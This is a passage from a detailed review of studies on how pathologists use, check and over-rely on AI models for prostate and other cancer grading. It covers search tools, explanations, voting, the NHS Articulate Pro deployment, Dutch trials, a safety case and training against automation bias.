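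The model may have found something real. Of the 28 patients with these images, 23 (82%) had cancer in another core, compared with 73% of all patients in the study, but that is a difference of only two or three patients. To tell whether the model had corrected the reviewers or just persuaded them, the researchers could have included harmless glands highlighted at random and counted how often the reviewers called those abnormal too.

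The same problem arises with any tool for checking a model. In this invented example, the model grades 80 of 100 biopsies correctly.

| | Right grades accepted (of 80) | Wrong grades accepted (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| No tool | 64 | 8 |
| Tool that makes every output more persuasive | 72 | 10 |
| Tool that helps tell right from wrong | 72 | 6 |

Pathologists might like both tools, but only the last column shows which of them helps people catch errors.

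### Searching for similar images

A pathologist who is unsure of a diagnosis often looks for similar cases in a textbook or online. *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making* (Cai, Reif and colleagues, 2019) describes SMILY, a search system the team built for this purpose. The pathologist submits an image, and SMILY shows similar images from past patients with their diagnoses, about 15 per page, but does not propose a grade.

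A neural network turns each image into a list of 128 numbers, which serve as coordinates. Images that look alike to the network end up close together, and the search returns the nearest ones. But the network may have matched the images on something irrelevant, such as the amount of connective tissue, so SMILY offers three ways to refine a search:

- **By region:** the pathologist crops the image to one gland, and SMILY searches again with only that part.
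- **By example:** she picks results that show the right feature, and SMILY searches from the average of their coordinates.
- **By concept:** she moves a slider to ask for more or less of a feature, such as fused glands.

To make the sliders, two pathologists labelled the features in 100 images. For each feature, a simple classifier found the direction from images without the feature towards images with it. If each image had two coordinates instead of 128, one image might be at (2, 3) and the direction for fused glands might be (2, 0). Moving the slider to +0.5 adds half that direction, so the new search starts from (3, 3).

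When pathologists compared search results without knowing which had been refined with the sliders, they saw more of the requested feature in the refined results in 99% of comparisons. At its maximum setting, though, the slider for fused glands sometimes returned benign tissue with small dots that looked like extremely fused glands.

Twelve pathologists then used SMILY on three prostate images each and a plain image search on three others. All the images had previously received conflicting diagnoses. The pathologists trusted SMILY more, rating its results as more useful (4.7 compared with 3.7 on a seven-point scale) and the system as more capable (6.0 compared with 4.7). Neither their accuracy nor their confidence in the diagnosis changed significantly, but with only 36 readings per system, the study could easily have missed a modest gain or loss.

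Some pathologists used the search in a more promising way. When the results surprised them, they wondered whether the search had gone wrong or they had overlooked something. One kept getting images of a precancerous change and said, "Now I'm questioning myself". To find out, pathologists cropped away whatever they thought was misleading the search and ran it again. This test is useful because its result can count against the pathologist's first reading. If the surprising images keep appearing after the crop, she has a reason to re-examine the slide.

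Other uses were riskier. Some pathologists felt reassured as more images appeared in the category they expected. But moving the slider towards fused glands will tend to bring up pattern 4 images whatever the biopsy shows, because fusion is one of the features that define pattern 4. One participant worried about injecting "too much of my interpretation" into the search. Cai and colleagues suggest a system could counter this by pointing out searches the user has not tried.

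The slider is safer to use for comparison. A pathologist can display glands ranging from separate to fused, with their past diagnoses, and judge where her own case belongs, though those diagnoses are also only pathologists' opinions.

### Showing the evidence for each criterion

*Improving Workflow Integration with xPath* (Gu, Liang and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool for grading meningiomas, tumours of the membranes around the brain. Pathologists grade these partly by counting features such as dividing cells. xPath proposes a grade and shows which criterion decided it. The pathologist can then open the list of cells it counted and find each one on the slide. If she rejects some of them, xPath updates the count and, if necessary, the grade.

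Checking an output is most useful when the count is near a cutoff between grades. In this grading system, a tumour with at least 20 dividing cells in ten microscope fields is grade 3. One participant accepted 19 dividing cells that xPath had identified, found five more and raised the grade.

Twelve pathologists and trainees, most of them residents, tested xPath. They graded 17 of 20 cases correctly with it and 7 of 12 with an ordinary slide viewer. With so few cases, the difference could be due to chance.

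Over-reliance caused all three errors participants made with xPath. They spent most of their effort on the evidence it listed and overlooked features it missed. One said, "I would forget that I should look at the entire case myself". A list of evidence makes false alarms easier to reject, but it can also draw attention away from what it omits. Participants still rated their confidence in their diagnoses with xPath at 6 out of 7.

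They also felt that xPath took much less effort, although they spent an average of 7 minutes and 13 seconds on each case, over a minute longer than with the ordinary viewer. Some of the extra time went into checking the model's findings.

For prostate cancer, a grading model that outlines each gland already lets a pathologist trace its result in a similar way. If it reports 55% pattern 4, she can look through the orange outlines and see how many she would have to reject to bring the figure below half. She still has to judge the borderline glands herself.

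### Heat maps and other explanations

A heat map, or saliency map, colours the parts of an image that seem to have influenced a prediction most. It can show when a model has relied on the wrong features. One participant in the xPath study used one to see that the model had probably counted neutrophils, a kind of white blood cell, as dividing cells. *Artificial intelligence in genitourinary pathology* (2025) recommends these maps for checking that a model focused on relevant glands and for detecting shortcuts it has learned from a particular laboratory's slides.

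But heat maps can mislead. Some of xPath's had colour scattered across the image or concentrated in the wrong place, and two participants found them hard to interpret. Plass and colleagues point out that different methods often produce different maps for the same image, and that users may not know which method produced a map or what that method's limits are.

Even an accurate map shows only which parts of the image influenced the model's label, not why they did. If a model wrongly labels a gland as pattern 4, the map will probably highlight that gland, just as it would if the label were right. *Decoding pathology* (2024) describes how a user can check whether the highlighted areas contain features typical of the predicted diagnosis, but warns that pathologists' expectations can bias this check. A pathologist who already suspects pattern 4 may take the highlighting of a doubtful gland as confirmation.

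In *The explainability paradox* (2022), Evans and colleagues studied pathologists' attitudes to several kinds of AI explanation. According to the xPath researchers, the study found that pathologists preferred simple visual explanations because these were closer to how they examine slides. Plass and colleagues, whose team included Evans, warn that ambiguous explanations can unintentionally support confirmation bias, so the explanations pathologists prefer may carry this risk.

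A counterfactual might be more useful for a disputed grade. It is a similar image that the model would label differently, such as a slightly better-formed gland that it would grade as pattern 3. The pathologist could then see what the decision depended on and judge whether that difference should matter. Good counterfactuals are difficult to produce, however. Gu and colleagues left them out of their 2024 experiment on dividing cells because their model produced poor ones.

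Participants in that experiment could also open a card explaining each of the model's marks, with a heat map, confidence scores, the likely stage of cell division and ten similar examples. Of the 29 people who used the model, 14 never opened a card. On average, participants opened cards for about 15% of the marks and looked at them for about four seconds.

A confidence score is quicker to read, but in *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, less experienced pathologists followed wrong advice even though the model had marked it as low-confidence.

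### Majority voting

Another approach is to ask more people. Gu and colleagues used the answers from the same experiment to test whether groups deciding by majority vote would rely on the model more appropriately than individuals do. The 32 participants came from ten American medical centres and included 12 specialists, 6 general pathologists, 10 residents and 4 medical students. Each participant looked for dividing cells in 48 images, which contained 88 such cells.

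The participants never met or discussed a case. After the experiment, a computer drew 100 random groups of each size and kept only the cells that more than half of a group had marked. To measure reliance, the researchers compared each group's vote with and without the model's help.

| | Kept a correct judgement when the model was wrong | Accepted the model's answer when it was right | Marked cells that were dividing | Dividing cells found | Staff time for 48 images |
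|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person with the model | 73.5% | 77.9% | 82.4% | 81.7% | 23 minutes |
| Three people | 96.4% | 85.2% | 90.2% | 84.3% | 69 minutes |
| Five people | 96.8% | 86.6% | 92.4% | 85.0% | 116 minutes |
| Nine people | 96.7% | 87.8% | 93.4% | 85.0% | 208 minutes |
| Model alone | | | 96.1% | 84.1% | |

Group times are the average time for one person multiplied by the number of people, and they exclude any delay in bringing people together. Most of the benefit came from adding the third person. Voting improved both kinds of reliance, unlike a tool that makes every output more persuasive.

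The improvement in the first column is probably too good to be due to voting alone. If three people each had a 26.5% chance of giving up a correct judgement, independently of one another, a majority would do so about 17% of the time:

3 × 0.265² × 0.735 + 0.265³ ≈ 0.17

The groups did so in only 3.6% of cases. One likely reason is that their figure includes only cells that the group had judged correctly without the model, and these may have been easier than the cells a single person happened to get right.

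Groups of three also did no better overall than the model alone. They found about the same share of the dividing cells as the model and made more false marks. Their marks were more accurate than one person's, but the difference was not statistically significant. It was significant for groups of five or more, but no group size found significantly more of the dividing cells than one person did.

Voting works best when people make different mistakes. A vote would usually remove the model's false marks, because fewer than half of the participants accepted each of them in most cases, but a majority accepted a few. A vote among pathologists whose grades had converged on the model's, as in the Istanbul study, would be less useful than a vote among people who had graded the biopsy before seeing the model's output.

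Voting also works less well for Gleason grading than for a yes-or-no question about a cell, because three pathologists can choose three different Grade Groups, leaving no majority. In the experiment on dividing cells, an antibody stain helped establish the right answer, but the reference standard for a borderline grade is usually only specialists' opinion.

Gu and colleagues suggest saving larger groups for cases where the model has low confidence or people often make mistakes. Three people would be enough when both the model and the pathologists are confident.

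### Asking a model questions

Some newer models can answer questions about an image in ordinary language, so a pathologist could ask one to explain its diagnosis. *The role of artificial intelligence-based foundation models and “copilots” in cancer pathology* (2025) describes PathChat, a 2024 model that was tested on multiple-choice questions covering 54 diagnoses. It was right 78.1% of the time from the image alone and 89.5% when it also had clinical information. These scores do not show whether a pathologist who questioned the model would notice its wrong answers.

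Those answers could be more convincing when they come from a model the pathologist can talk to. *Digital pathology and artificial intelligence in breast and gynecologic oncology* warns that such models can confidently describe features that are not in the image, or cite publications that do not exist. A pathologist who asks why a core is 3+4 might get the answer that several glands are fused. That explanation is useful only if she can find the fused glands. It would be better to ask which glands the model means and examine them than to ask whether it is sure, because the answer to that would give her nothing to check on the slide.

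The evidence from other fields of medicine is mixed and comes partly from older models. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) cites a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model performed well alone. A later trial found a modest improvement. Neither result shows whether the doctors rejected more of the model's errors. A trial could test this by giving pathologists some wrong grades and counting how many they reject with and without a conversation with the model.

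## What happens in hospitals when the pathologist and the model disagree?

In the main hospital study, a disagreement usually led to a second opinion or an extra stain, and pathologists usually kept their original report. Pathologists at two English hospitals changed 21 of 386 reports after seeing a model's output, and five of those changes could have affected the patient's care. About half of the changed grades matched the model's, and the others differed from both the model's grade and the pathologist's original one.

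### The Articulate Pro study

In a study called Articulate Pro, Browning and colleagues tested Paige Prostate on patients' biopsies as they arrived. The University of Oxford's *Study shows AI can be safely deployed in NHS prostate cancer diagnosis* (2026) names the three NHS trusts that took part, in Oxford, Bristol, and Coventry and Warwickshire. The published results list them as A, B and C, in random order. Eleven specialists in urological pathology reported 1,049 cases with the software. A case is all the samples from one patient's biopsy.

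Paige Prostate first classifies each slide as suspicious or not. On a suspicious slide, it puts a crosshair on the spot most likely to be cancer. A second module then proposes a Gleason score, estimates the amount of tumour and shows where each Gleason pattern is. Paige trained the software by weak supervision on slides and reports from a New York cancer hospital, and the English hospitals did not adjust it to their own slides. The study began in June 2022 and lasted about two years, so the versions tested are now more than two years old.

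The hospitals introduced the model in four phases.

| Phase | How the pathologists worked | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Baseline | As usual, without the model | 564 |
| 2. Pilot | Second read, for practice | 59 |
| 3. Second read | Recorded a diagnosis, then saw the output and settled disagreements | 386 |
| 4. Concurrent read | Could see the output at any time | 604 |

Only hospitals A and B completed the third phase. Hospital C gave up after 11 cases because entering the data and settling the disagreements took too long. The table lists those 11 cases as part of the pilot.

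Before using the model on patients, all 11 pathologists attended compulsory sessions led by other pathologists. They received written guidance and could practise on a test version of the software. Each then viewed about 20 cases that showed good and difficult examples of diagnoses, grades and model outputs. The pilot gave them further practice. Browning and colleagues suggest that other hospitals could follow the same steps to check a model and decide how long to keep the second read. But the researchers did not compare trained pathologists with untrained ones, so nobody knows how much the training helped.

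### How the hospitals settled a disagreement

In the second-read phase, a pathologist first finished the case without the model, getting any extra stains, deeper cuts or second opinions she thought it needed. She locked her diagnosis in the study's software before opening the model's output. For certain disagreements, she had to arrange adjudication before releasing the report.

The pathologist and the model disagreed about the diagnosis if the model marked a suspicious area in a case she considered benign, or marked nothing in a case she considered cancer or ASAP. They disagreed about the grade if the model's highest Grade Group for the case differed from hers. She could disregard a false mark if the patient clearly had cancer elsewhere, and she could disregard any grade the model gave to tissue she did not consider cancerous. The rules also exempted the 18 disagreements between Grade Groups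 4 and 5, because these rarely affect the immediate choice of treatment.

The pathologist chose whether to order immunohistochemistry or ask a colleague. The colleague could see both the first pathologist's diagnosis and the model's, so the second opinion was not independent of either. Browning and colleagues chose this arrangement because it resembles normal practice, in which a pathologist asks a colleague a specific question, such as whether a borderline tumour is 3+4 or 4+3.

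Disagreements about grade were common. The pathologist and the model chose the same Grade Group in 117 of 183 cancers at hospital A (kappa 0.51) and in 50 of 98 at hospital B (kappa 0.38). The study's pathologists had a kappa of 0.63 with one another when they graded a shared set of cases at the start. The figures are only roughly comparable because the cases were different, but the model seems to have agreed with these specialists less than they agreed among themselves.

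| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases in the second-read phase | 250 | 136 | 386 |
| Adjudicated under the rules | 91 | 51 | 142 |
| Adjudicated by the pathologist's choice | 14 | 2 | 16 |
| Reports changed | 12 | 9 | 21 |
| Changes with a possible effect on care | 3 | 2 | 5 |

Adjudication left the first report unchanged in about 87% of cases. That does not prove those reports were right, since a colleague who knows the first diagnosis may be inclined to support it. The hospitals adjudicated about 32 cases for every change that could have affected a patient's care, which helps explain why hospital C could not keep up.

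### Where the changed grades ended up

Nineteen of the 21 changes were to the Grade Group. Browning and colleagues list the grades for each case, so readers can see how often the model's grade prevailed.

| Final Grade Group | Cases | Example: pathologist, model, final |
|---|---|---|
| The model's | 9 | 3, 2, 2 |
| Between the pathologist's and the model's | 4 | 2, 4, 3 |
| Beyond the model's, in the same direction | 3 | 3, 4, 5 |
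| In the opposite direction from the model's | 2 | 3, 4, 2 |
| Different from a grade both had chosen | 1 | 4, 4, 3 |

If the pathologists had adopted the model's grade in these 19 cases, they would have reached the final grade in only nine. In two others, they would have moved further from it, because the pathologist had chosen Grade Group 3 and the model 4, but the final grade was 2. In these cases, the model's output was more useful as a reason to look again than as a grade to adopt.

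A second look can change a grade whatever prompts it, though. In one case the pathologist and the model both assigned Grade Group 4, but the final grade was 3. Second opinions on randomly chosen cases would probably have changed some grades too. Hospital B already has a second pathologist review every prostate case, so some of its nine changes might have happened without the model. To test how well the model identifies cases that need another look, researchers could send an equal number of random cases for a second opinion and compare how many grades change.

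The pathologist and the model initially disagreed in 18 of the 19 cases, and in 16 of those the final grade moved towards the model's. The first grade may have been too high or too low, as the model's grade suggested, or the model's grade may have influenced the colleague who gave the second opinion. An independent panel could have helped to tell these explanations apart, but Browning and colleagues did not use one because it would have delayed patients' reports. Without a panel, they also could not count how often a wrong grade replaced a correct one, which researchers did count in the tumour-cell experiment.

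At each hospital, a board that included a pathologist and a urologist or oncologist judged whether the changes could have affected care. Nine of the 19 new grades crossed the border between Grade Groups 2 and 3, but the boards thought only two of these could have made a difference. One man's grade fell from 3 to 2, which made active surveillance an option, though he chose hormones and radiotherapy. Another man's grade rose from 2 to 3. Doctors did not offer him surveillance, and he had his prostate removed.

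A third man's grade rose from 3 to 4, which made treatment more likely than watchful waiting, in which doctors mainly treat symptoms if they appear. The other two changes that could have affected care were changes in diagnosis. One man's biopsy went from benign to ASAP, so his doctors would be quicker to repeat the biopsy if his PSA rose. The other man's biopsy went from benign to cancer.

### A stain that waited for the model

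The change from benign to cancer shows how a pathologist may work differently when she knows a model will check the case. The pathologist here had noticed a tiny focus and thought it was probably benign. She considered ordering a stain to make sure, but she expected the model to mark the focus as suspicious when it ran later. She recorded the case as benign without the stain. The model did mark the focus, and the final diagnosis after staining was Grade Group 1 cancer. The man went on active surveillance, which his doctors would not have offered for a benign result.

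The study's totals include this as a diagnosis that changed because of the model. But Browning and colleagues say that the pathologist would have requested the stain even without the model. The model may therefore have corrected a mistake that she would not have made without it. If the model had not marked the focus, the man's cancer might have gone undiagnosed.

In a second read, a pathologist's first diagnosis can therefore depend on whether she expects the model to check it. She may also become more cautious. At hospital A, ASAP made up 9.2% of diagnoses in the second-read phase, compared with 6.0% at baseline and 3.9% in the concurrent phase. Browning and colleagues suggest that pathologists may have examined cases more closely to avoid missing something the model would find, though the differences could also be due to chance. They recommend that hospitals address such changes in behaviour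 through training and shared experience.

### What does it mean when the model marks nothing?

The model's most useful function, as ranked by the eight pathologists who replied to the final survey, was supporting a benign diagnosis when it had marked nothing suspicious. All eight were confident that most such cases would turn out to be benign or, at most, contain a precancerous change that the study grouped with benign tissue. They also agreed that the model did not generally miss suspicious areas.

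In the second-read phase, the negative predictive value (the share of unmarked cases that are benign) was lower than the pathologists' confidence might suggest.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second read | 23 of 30 (77%) | 20 of 24 (83%) | Not completed |
| Concurrent read | 60 of 62 (97%) | 28 of 28 (100%) | 26 of 30 (87%) |

Eleven of the 54 unmarked cases in the second-read phase were not benign. Nine were ASAP and two were cancer. Paige had not trained the software to identify ASAP as a separate category, and pathologists often disagree about it because it has no clear criteria. If only definite cancer counts, the model was correct in 52 of the 54 cases. But a patient with ASAP may need another biopsy, so pathologists should not assume that an unmarked case needs no follow-up.

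The low percentages also reflect the mix of patients. At hospital A, 84% of the cases in this phase were cancer or ASAP, so there were few benign cases for the model to classify correctly. If half of the cases had been benign, the negative predictive value would have been about 95% with the same sensitivity and specificity.

In the concurrent phase, the combined figure rose from 80% to 95%, and all six of the model's misses were ASAP. Some of this improvement may not be real, because the study judged the model against the final report, which the pathologist wrote with the output available. If the model missed a small focus and the pathologist, reassured by the lack of marks, missed it too, she would report the case as benign and the model's miss would count as a correct result. This was less likely in the second-read phase, because the pathologist had already recorded her own diagnosis and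 had to arrange adjudication if the model disagreed.

The survey came after the concurrent phase, so the pathologists' confidence fits what they had seen most recently. "Most" is also literally accurate, since 77% of unmarked cases were benign. But pathologists can't conclude that the model's misses are rare just because they rarely notice one. Browning and colleagues advise pathologists to keep examining all the tissue on every slide.

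### Fewer stains and, at one hospital, faster reports

To measure the effect on the laboratories' work, Browning and colleagues compared the concurrent phase with the baseline.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases with extra stains, baseline | 39% | 26% | 40% |
| Cases with extra stains, concurrent read | 24% | 14% | 21% |
| Change in average turnaround, adjusted for diagnosis | 30 hours shorter | 6 hours longer | 29 hours shorter |

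The fall in staining was statistically significant at all three hospitals, even after adjustment for the mix of diagnoses. Only hospital A had a statistically significant change in turnaround, the time from a sample's arrival in the laboratory to the release of the report. Turnaround includes waiting, so a 30-hour reduction does not mean 30 hours less work. Hospital A had the most cases in the study and had built the model into its existing laboratory software. At hospital B, the double reporting is timed around the meetings where doctors discuss treatment, so a quicker first reading may not lead to an earlier report.

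A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes. Browning and colleagues report no major changes in the laboratories' procedures, but two of the four pathologists in hospital C's concurrent phase did not take part in its baseline. Pathologists at all three hospitals may also have become more efficient for reasons unrelated to the model.

Ordering fewer stains saves money, but it benefits patients only if the omitted stains were unnecessary. The proportions of benign, ASAP and cancer diagnoses did not change significantly between the two phases, which makes a large number of missed cancers unlikely. A few cancers could still have gone unnoticed, because the researchers did not follow the patients to see whether cancer appeared later. Only one of the eight pathologists in the survey thought the model might reduce requests for stains, and six were neutral. The pathologists may have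 been ordering fewer stains without realising it.

The study's two main benefits came from different phases. The 21 changed reports came from the second-read phase, when certain disagreements required adjudication. The savings in staining and time came from the concurrent phase, which required no adjudication. A hospital that adopts concurrent reading for its speed cannot assume it will also get the corrections. At hospital A, the share of cases with a second opinion fell from 8.3% at baseline to 5.7% in the concurrent phase, though this could be due to chance. If the model is most useful for prompting pathologists to look again, fewer second opinions could make it less useful.

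Browning and colleagues estimate that using the model throughout the UK could improve 3,000 to 5,000 reports a year, based on the 5.4% of reports that changed in the study and the country's 70,000 to 100,000 annual biopsies. If adjudication were as frequent as in the study, there would also be about 29,000 to 41,000 adjudications a year. But they argue that the benefit could be larger outside specialist centres, because most prostate biopsies are read by pathologists who have less expertise in reading them.

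Paige had a commercial interest in the results. It helped design the study and write the paper, and Browning and colleagues disclose that one author works for the company and another worked there at the time. Public bodies paid for the study, and Paige did not analyse the data.

### Two Dutch studies

A Dutch trial kept a safeguard for the cases in which the English pathologists found the model most reassuring. *Prospective Clinical Implementation of Paige Prostate Detect Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (Flach, van Dooijeweert and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the trial, CONFIDENT P, which tested the detection module on 82 patients. The hospital used the model in alternate two-week periods. In the other periods, pathologists received the extra stain for every biopsy from the start. With the model, they ordered the stain only if they needed it, except that they had to order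 it for every slide that looked benign. The stain could therefore still reveal a cancer that both the pathologist and the model had missed.

Staining per detected cancer fell by 45% when counted by patient and by 59% when counted by slide. The trial saved 34 stains at €50 each, or €1,700 in total. Pathologists were confident or highly confident in 80% of their diagnoses with the model and 56% without it. They took a median of 139 seconds per slide with the model and 112 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

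The savings may not all be due to the model, because the trial introduced it and ended automatic staining at the same time, and had no group in which pathologists ordered stains as needed without a model. The English hospitals already stained only some cases at baseline, so their results are better evidence that the model reduces staining. ISRCTN's *Clinical implementation of artificial intelligence assistance in pathology workflow*, the trial's entry in a public registry, describes it as a non-randomised study at a single centre and lists Paige among the funders.

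CONFIDENT P tested detection, while the Dutch study of 2026, *Influence of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Gleason Grading and Prostate Cancer Detection*, also tested grading. A single pathologist read each sample from its 130 consecutive cases and settled any disagreement with the model without a second reader. Of the 30 changes of grade described earlier, 24 were by one grade group and six by two. In 279 of 283 samples, the specialists' diagnoses with and without the model agreed on whether cancer was present. The other four samples all involved Grade Group 1 tumours.

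The Dutch specialists changed 16.5% of their grades (30 of 182), while the English hospitals changed the grade in 6.5% of cancers (19 of 293). Eleven of the 30 Dutch changes were between Grade Groups 1 and 2, but none of the English changes moved a cancer into or out of Grade Group 1. One reason may be that the Dutch researchers counted each sample separately. In England, only the case's highest grade counted, so a change in one sample often left the case's grade the same.

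Another reason may be that the English pathologists usually involved a colleague in settling disagreements with the model, whereas a specialist working alone can adopt the model's grade as soon as she sees it. Involving a colleague could have prevented some bad changes, some good ones or both. An independent panel could show which kind was more common by grading the 30 Dutch samples without knowing the earlier grades.

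### "Discrepant" rather than "wrong"

Hospitals also have to decide in advance how dangerous a disagreement is. Jia, Verrill and colleagues (2025) did this for one of the Articulate Pro hospitals in *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis*. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. The team followed a biopsy's path through the laboratory, listed eight hazards and rated the risk of each. Like the main study, the safety case had two authors who worked for Paige, one of whom has since left the company.

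One of the hazards is that the model gives a Gleason score "discrepant" with the pathologist's. Jia and colleagues avoided the word "wrong" because more than one score can be reasonable for a borderline tumour, and because the model learned from human opinions.

In one reported case, the model graded a slide as 4+4 and the pathologist graded it as 3+4, a difference of two Grade Groups. She kept her grade because, at low magnification, most of the glands were well formed and separate, and only a few were poorly formed. A colleague could check these features on the slide, which makes her decision easier to defend than one based on a general distrust of the model.

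The model can also mislead pathologists when it classifies a slide correctly but marks the wrong place. On one slide in the English study, the crosshair was on benign tissue, while the cancer, 0.6 mm long, was elsewhere. In an earlier study of the same software, a pathologist correctly diagnosed cancer but changed the diagnosis to benign after seeing a crosshair on benign tissue, even though the model had also classified the slide as cancerous. Paige has since added a map of all the suspicious tissue, which included the 0.6 mm cancer and some benign areas.

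The team rated each risk by combining its probability and severity in a grid. They gave a discrepant Gleason score a "medium" probability, meaning it can happen but not often, and a "moderate" severity, because doctors also consider PSA and other findings when choosing a treatment. Together these made the risk moderate, which the team considered acceptable.

The team had little data from use when they made these ratings. In the second-read phase, the pathologist and the model disagreed on the Grade Group in 114 of 281 cancers, or 96 excluding the exempt disagreements between 4 and 5. The team rated single slides while the study compared whole cases, so the two are not directly comparable. But if a disagreement in about a third of cancers counts as frequent, the risk would be "major" on the team's grid, and their rules require hospitals to mitigate every major risk. Compulsory adjudication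 would be one way, but the hospitals did not require it in the concurrent phase.

Jia and colleagues rely partly on training to control the risks, by teaching pathologists when the model tends to fail. For example, when cores lie very close together on a slide, the model may mark too much tissue and miscalculate the tumour's length. A pathologist who knows this can measure the tumour herself.

The software also hides its output until the pathologist clicks a button. The team hopes this will encourage her to form her own opinion first, but she can click the button as soon as she opens the case, without recording a diagnosis.

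The team recommends that hospitals keep a log of the pathologists' and the model's diagnoses, audit it regularly and record why a pathologist disagreed with the model. They did not assess whether pathologists relied on the model too much or too little, because the software was still new to the hospitals. They warn that pathologists may gradually check less carefully after the model has agreed with them many times. That would be a serious weakness, because the pathologist's final decision is one of the listed safeguards against seven of the eight hazards.

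## Which kinds of training teach people when to reject a model's advice?

The most promising approach is to teach people where a particular model goes wrong, though the evidence comes from online crowdworkers, not doctors. This training raised accuracy by about five percentage points in one experiment but made no difference in a second task. General education about AI has less support. Doctors who had completed a 20-hour AI course still diagnosed less accurately when a language model gave them faulty advice. No controlled trial seems to have tested whether any training makes pathologists better at rejecting wrong advice.

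### What exists in pathology

In 2024, Gu and colleagues noted that pathology lacked data on how to develop appropriate reliance, and the studies described so far do not provide it. Google's trial and the English hospitals had no untrained comparison group.

The experiments that measured over-reliance taught participants the task but little about the model. Rosbach and colleagues introduced participants to the screen and checked that they could define tumour-cell percentage. Gu and colleagues used a tutorial that gave no details of the AI. The survey by Meyer and colleagues comes closest to a test of training. In that survey, information about a model's accuracy and reasoning did not significantly change how much people relied on the model.

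Recommendations already go beyond this evidence. *Five Strategies Against the AI Complacency Trap* (Casu, 2026) suggests that pathologists practise on cases where the AI is demonstrably wrong, but cites no trial of such practice. Casu is the chief medical officer of a company that makes pathology software.

Researchers in other fields have tried four approaches. Applied to a grading model, each would teach a pathologist something different.

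| Training | What she might learn |
|---|---|
| A warning about automation bias | "People tend to follow a model without checking enough." |
| Practice that includes the model's failures | "It gave me a wrong 4+3, and I accepted it." |
| Rules about the model's weak areas | "Ignore its grade on crushed tissue." |
| Practice with information the model lacks | "It doesn't know that this man has had hormone treatment." |

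### More suspicion or better judgement?

Training can reduce over-reliance simply by making people reject more advice, both correct and incorrect. Suppose a pathologist and a model disagree on 30 biopsies, and the model is right on 20 and the pathologist on the other 10.

| Effect of training | Correct advice accepted (of 20) | Wrong advice accepted (of 10) | Final grades correct (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
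| No training | 16 | 4 | 22 |
| She suspects everything | 10 | 1 | 19 |
| She knows where the model fails | 16 | 1 | 25 |

Both kinds of training cut over-reliance from 40% to 10%, so they would get the same score on a test that used only wrong advice. But the suspicious pathologist now rejects half of the correct advice and grades fewer biopsies correctly than before training.

A simple measure of how well the pathologist tells good advice from bad is the share of correct advice she accepts minus the share of wrong advice she accepts. Without training, the difference is 80% − 40% = 40 points. General suspicion makes her accept less of both, but the difference is still 50% − 10% = 40 points, so her judgment of the advice has not improved. Knowing where the model fails raises the difference to 70 points.

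Suspicion would help if the model were worse. If it were right on 10 of the 30 biopsies and she were right on 20, the same change in her habits would raise her total from 20 to 23, but the gap would still be 40 points.

### Telling people about automation bias

The best-known recent trial took place in Pakistan in 2025 and is reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 doctors first completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. They then diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, which has since been superseded. The researchers chose 22 of the doctors at random and planted errors in three of the six recommendations available to them.

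| | Sound advice in all six cases | Errors in three of six | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

These averages mix the three flawed cases with the three sound ones. If both groups did equally well on the sound cases, the loss on the flawed ones would be about 28 points for reasoning and 37 for the first-choice diagnosis. They may not have, because a doctor who noticed one error might have distrusted the sound recommendations too. Consulting the model was also optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of each group did so. The effect on doctors who read the faulty advice may therefore have been larger.

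The trial shows that a long course with a section on critical evaluation did not make doctors immune to the model's errors. It does not show that the course was useless. *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar, 2025), the plan registered before the trial, had every doctor take the training, which left no untrained group for comparison. Untrained doctors might have done even worse.

Some students also became less accurate when they used AI after a shorter lesson. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 second-year medical students a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, followed by a case to diagnose. The students ranked the possible diagnoses, used a chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students and fell for 26. Both groups felt more influenced by the AI than the students whose accuracy stayed the same, so feeling influenced did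 not show whether the AI had helped. Every student attended the lecture, so its effect is unknown.

Gu and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which teaching people about AI improved their accuracy only marginally, and suggest that it is hard to teach enough in a short time. A warning about automation bias also doesn't show which outputs are wrong, so a pathologist who remembers it still has to judge whether a particular Gleason score of 4+3 is correct.

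### Meeting the model's mistakes in practice

The practice of training people by showing them a system's failures comes from research on industrial automation. In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey asked 24 people to manage a simulated process-control system with a decision aid that diagnosed faults. Participants who had seen rare failures of the aid during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, though some still checked too little.

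Training pathologists to check a model's advice more is a better aim than training them to distrust it more, because a check can confirm correct advice as well as expose an error. But checking helps only if the tissue shows whether the advice is right, and a borderline gland may not show this.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested categories that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

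| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

No group saw errors from the start, so the experiment cannot show how much the error-free introduction contributed. But a hospital could easily give its pathologists the same introduction by demonstrating a grading model on straightforward biopsies.

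Pathologists may become too suspicious of a model if half their practice cases contain model errors but the model errs on only one case in ten in actual use. Trainers can reduce this risk by stating the true error rate and including plenty of correct outputs. Feedback also matters, because pathologists seldom find out in routine work that a borderline grade was wrong.

### Teaching where a model is weak

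People learn more from an individual mistake if they can tell which other cases it applies to. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) chose practice examples that each represented a group of similar cases in which the same response to the AI is usually best.

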